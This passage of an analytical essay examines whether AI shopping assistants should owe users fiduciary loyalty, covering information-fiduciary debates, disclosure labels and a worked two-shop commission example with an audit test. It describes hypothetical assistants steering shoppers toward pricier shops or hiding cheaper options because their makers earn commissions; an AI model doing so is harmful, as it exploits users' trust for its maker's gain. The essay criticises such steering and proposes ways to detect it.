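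Suppose a bank pays an assistant's maker $100 for every customer who takes out its credit card. Even without authority over the assistant, the department could ask the bank about the payment and perhaps restrict it. That could work well in finance, where companies that pay for customers usually need a licence. It would not help someone shopping for an air fryer, since the department doesn't supervise merchants.

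### Loyalty as part of the software's job

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own in matters that person has entrusted to them. Robin Berjon, who works on web standards, argued in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021) that browsers should owe such duties too. A browser acts for its users in almost everything they do online, and they have no practical way to supervise it. Doctorow (2024), who writes about technology and power, took up the idea in a post calling for loyal user agents.

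*The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890) advises only the people who write internet standards. Berjon's argument goes further by applying a similar priority for users to the companies that make the software, which have more to lose because they may have to give up revenue.

The W3C TAG, the web consortium's architecture group, also counts loyalty among a user agent's duties, but it relies on competition and scrutiny rather than courts to enforce them. Users can switch to another free browser, and security researchers publicise bad behaviour. The group adds that a browser whose makers stop caring about users must lose users quickly, or other companies will copy it.

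Brave's history supports only part of this. Publicity led to a quick correction, but Brave did not visibly lose users. Publicity may also work less well for AI assistants. Anyone could compare the address they typed into Brave with the one that opened, but a shopper has no impartial answer to compare with her assistant's.

#### Making loyalty a legal duty

Some researchers therefore want the law to enforce loyalty. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes that both the company that trains an agent's model and the company that offers the agent to users be fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. They would have to act in the user's best interests within the task she delegated, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest". According to the news site Forkast, Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Y. Wu and Jennifer King published the brief on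 25 August 2026 and argue that disclosure rules fail because users often can't see conflicts such as affiliate fees.

Including the model's developer matters because steering can begin long before a user asks a question. The law firm ZwillGen gives the example of training incentives that shape a system's recommendations, and notes that developers currently have no inherent fiduciary relationship with their users.

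The word "undisclosed" leaves some room for conflicts that the user knows about. Many US states let a real estate agent represent both the buyer and the seller of a house if both consent, although The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, which argues that AI shopping agents should have the duties of human agents, says this is not allowed. A duty of loyalty thus requires an agent to disclose the conflict, get the client's consent, and still deal with her fairly, which is much more than putting a tag beside a link.

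On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act. According to Forkast, the draft would create fiduciary-style duties that users cannot waive, so a company couldn't remove them through its terms of service. No such duties are law yet.

The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger when an assistant knows a lot about its user. Erickson (2026) argues that conversational agents should meet a standard of care that reflects their access to people's private lives, including their mental health and finances. Unlike an ordinary shop assistant, a chatbot may know that a customer is behind on her rent. If a payday lender is paying the chatbot's maker, that knowledge makes her easier to exploit.

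People could trust a duty of loyalty too much. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that fiduciary duties let people delegate work to human agents they can't closely oversee. If companies called their assistants fiduciaries before courts could enforce the duty, users might become less careful without getting the protection. Researchers at NYU Law are studying how to verify that AI systems comply with fiduciary duties in fields that already have them, such as health and finance.

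### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Much of this repeats an earlier debate about social networks and search engines. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in the 2010s that the law treat such companies as "information fiduciaries". People entrust them with personal information, much as patients confide in doctors, so he argued that they should owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality. Under his proposal, the companies could still make money from the information, as long as they did not use it in ways that betrayed users' trust.

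Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Doctors do not normally profit from working against their patients, they argued, but a social network that sells targeted ads profits from keeping users online and collecting their data. A strict duty would therefore threaten the whole business, while a weak one would change little. They also feared that the proposal would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' market power.

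Balkin replied that companies must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority. He also thought governments could impose fiduciary duties and enforce competition law at the same time. His answer about shareholders is convincing, since directors may not ignore safety rules to raise profits. The objection about business models is harder to answer, but it applies less to commissions than to social media. An assistant can earn commissions without letting them affect which products it recommends, whereas a social network that sells targeted ads cannot easily stop using people's data.

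Even if Balkin was right about personal information, paid recommendations are a somewhat different problem. LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* argues that fiduciary duties extend naturally to companies that hold people's information, because the law has long applied them to anyone entrusted with something valuable. It treats platforms' recommendations as a separate function. An assistant could keep its user's information confidential and still be paid to recommend a worse air fryer.

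In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that the information fiduciary proposal never took hold in law because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law requires: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by the user, and a user whose trust makes her vulnerable. He argues that AI systems are different because companies market them as advisers and therapists.

A request for an air fryer under $100 fits his account fairly well because the shopper has given the assistant a purpose and delegated the choice. She is not very vulnerable, though, since the worst likely result is a mediocre air fryer. Someone who asks how to pay for insulin is much more vulnerable, so there is a good case for starting with finance and health, as the Stanford brief's emphasis on high stakes suggests.

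### Pachal's case against labels on sources

In *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, the journalist Pachal (2026) agrees that loyalty matters more than labels. He criticizes the idea that an assistant should label sources with a commercial interest, such as reviews that earn affiliate commissions. GetCited found that 86 percent of shopping answers drew on at least one such page, so nearly every shopping answer would carry a label, and Pachal doubts that the label would still mean anything.

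He compares asking an assistant about air fryers to hiring a researcher, who is supposed to read the brochures, allow for their bias and report the best choice. He thinks it would be silly to make her label every brochure and hand them all over. A label might also make people think the AI company had been paid, when the money went to the publisher. He sees little sign that people want to check sources themselves, citing Pew's finding that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1 percent of visits.

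Pachal is right that a label on almost every answer would tell users very little, so a notice could appear only when commercial pages make up most of an answer's sources. GetCited's figures imply that it would then be on 5 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 17 percent of Perplexity's. The notice could also prevent the misunderstanding about who was paid by saying, "Most of the reviews behind this answer earn commissions from shops."

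The low click rate is a reason to put such a notice in the answer. A list of citations is a poor substitute because hardly anyone opens the sources to see the disclosures there.

Pachal also suggests that an AI able to solve hard mathematical problems can probably judge the commercial intent of a brand's web page. That ability is not enough, since ads labelled as paid still swayed some models in the drug study.

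His comparison with a researcher is a good argument for disclosing payments to the assistant's own maker. A client may not care who printed each brochure, but she would want to know if an air fryer manufacturer was paying her researcher. At least for now, far fewer answers would involve such payments than rely on affiliate-funded reviews, so a notice about them would tell her more.

### Two shops, equal and unequal commissions

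Suppose two shops sell the Crispo 4, a fictional air fryer, with the same delivery and returns policies. Shop A charges $89 and Shop B charges $94. An assistant recommends one of the shops and adds an affiliate link.

| Commission rates | Earned from Shop A | Earned from Shop B | Gain from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent from both | $4.45 | $4.70 | $0.25 |
| 5 percent from A, 10 percent from B | $4.45 | $9.40 | $4.95 |

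In both cases the shopper loses $5 if the assistant sends her to Shop B. The company's incentive to send her there is about 20 times greater when the rates differ, but some incentive remains when they are equal, because 5 percent of a higher price is a larger commission. Only an equal flat fee would make the company indifferent between the two shops.

A label on affiliate links, like the one the US bill would require, could have the same wording in every case. The shopper would learn that the company earns a commission, but not that Shop B pays twice the rate or charges $5 more. If the label also had to state how payment affected the choice, as the FTC's order requires of LendEDU, she would have a reason to check other prices.

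If the reasoning in the CFPB's circular applied to air fryers, the company could accept either set of commissions but could not recommend Shop B because of them. It could still list Shop B first for a reason that mattered to the shopper, such as faster delivery. Equal rates would make improper steering between the two shops less likely, but the company could still get into trouble for hiding a third shop that sold the Crispo 4 for $85 and paid no commission.

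A duty of loyalty would require the assistant to look for that third shop and recommend it if its service was as good. It might also have to tell the shopper that the fan oven she mentioned earlier will do the same job, even though the company earns nothing if she doesn't buy an air fryer. Equal commissions do not remove this conflict, since any sale pays more than none. Under a strict version of the duty, the company would have to refuse the commissions or pass them on to her. A more lenient version would let it keep them if she had agreed after a clear explanation and they didn't influence the advice.

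An auditor with access to the company's software could change only the commission rates and see whether the advice changes. If the assistant recommends Shop B when B pays 10 percent and A pays 5, but switches to Shop A when the auditor swaps the rates, the recommendation depended on the commission. If both shops pay the same rate, swapping would change nothing, so the auditor would have to set both commissions to zero and see whether the assistant now finds the third shop or mentions the oven.
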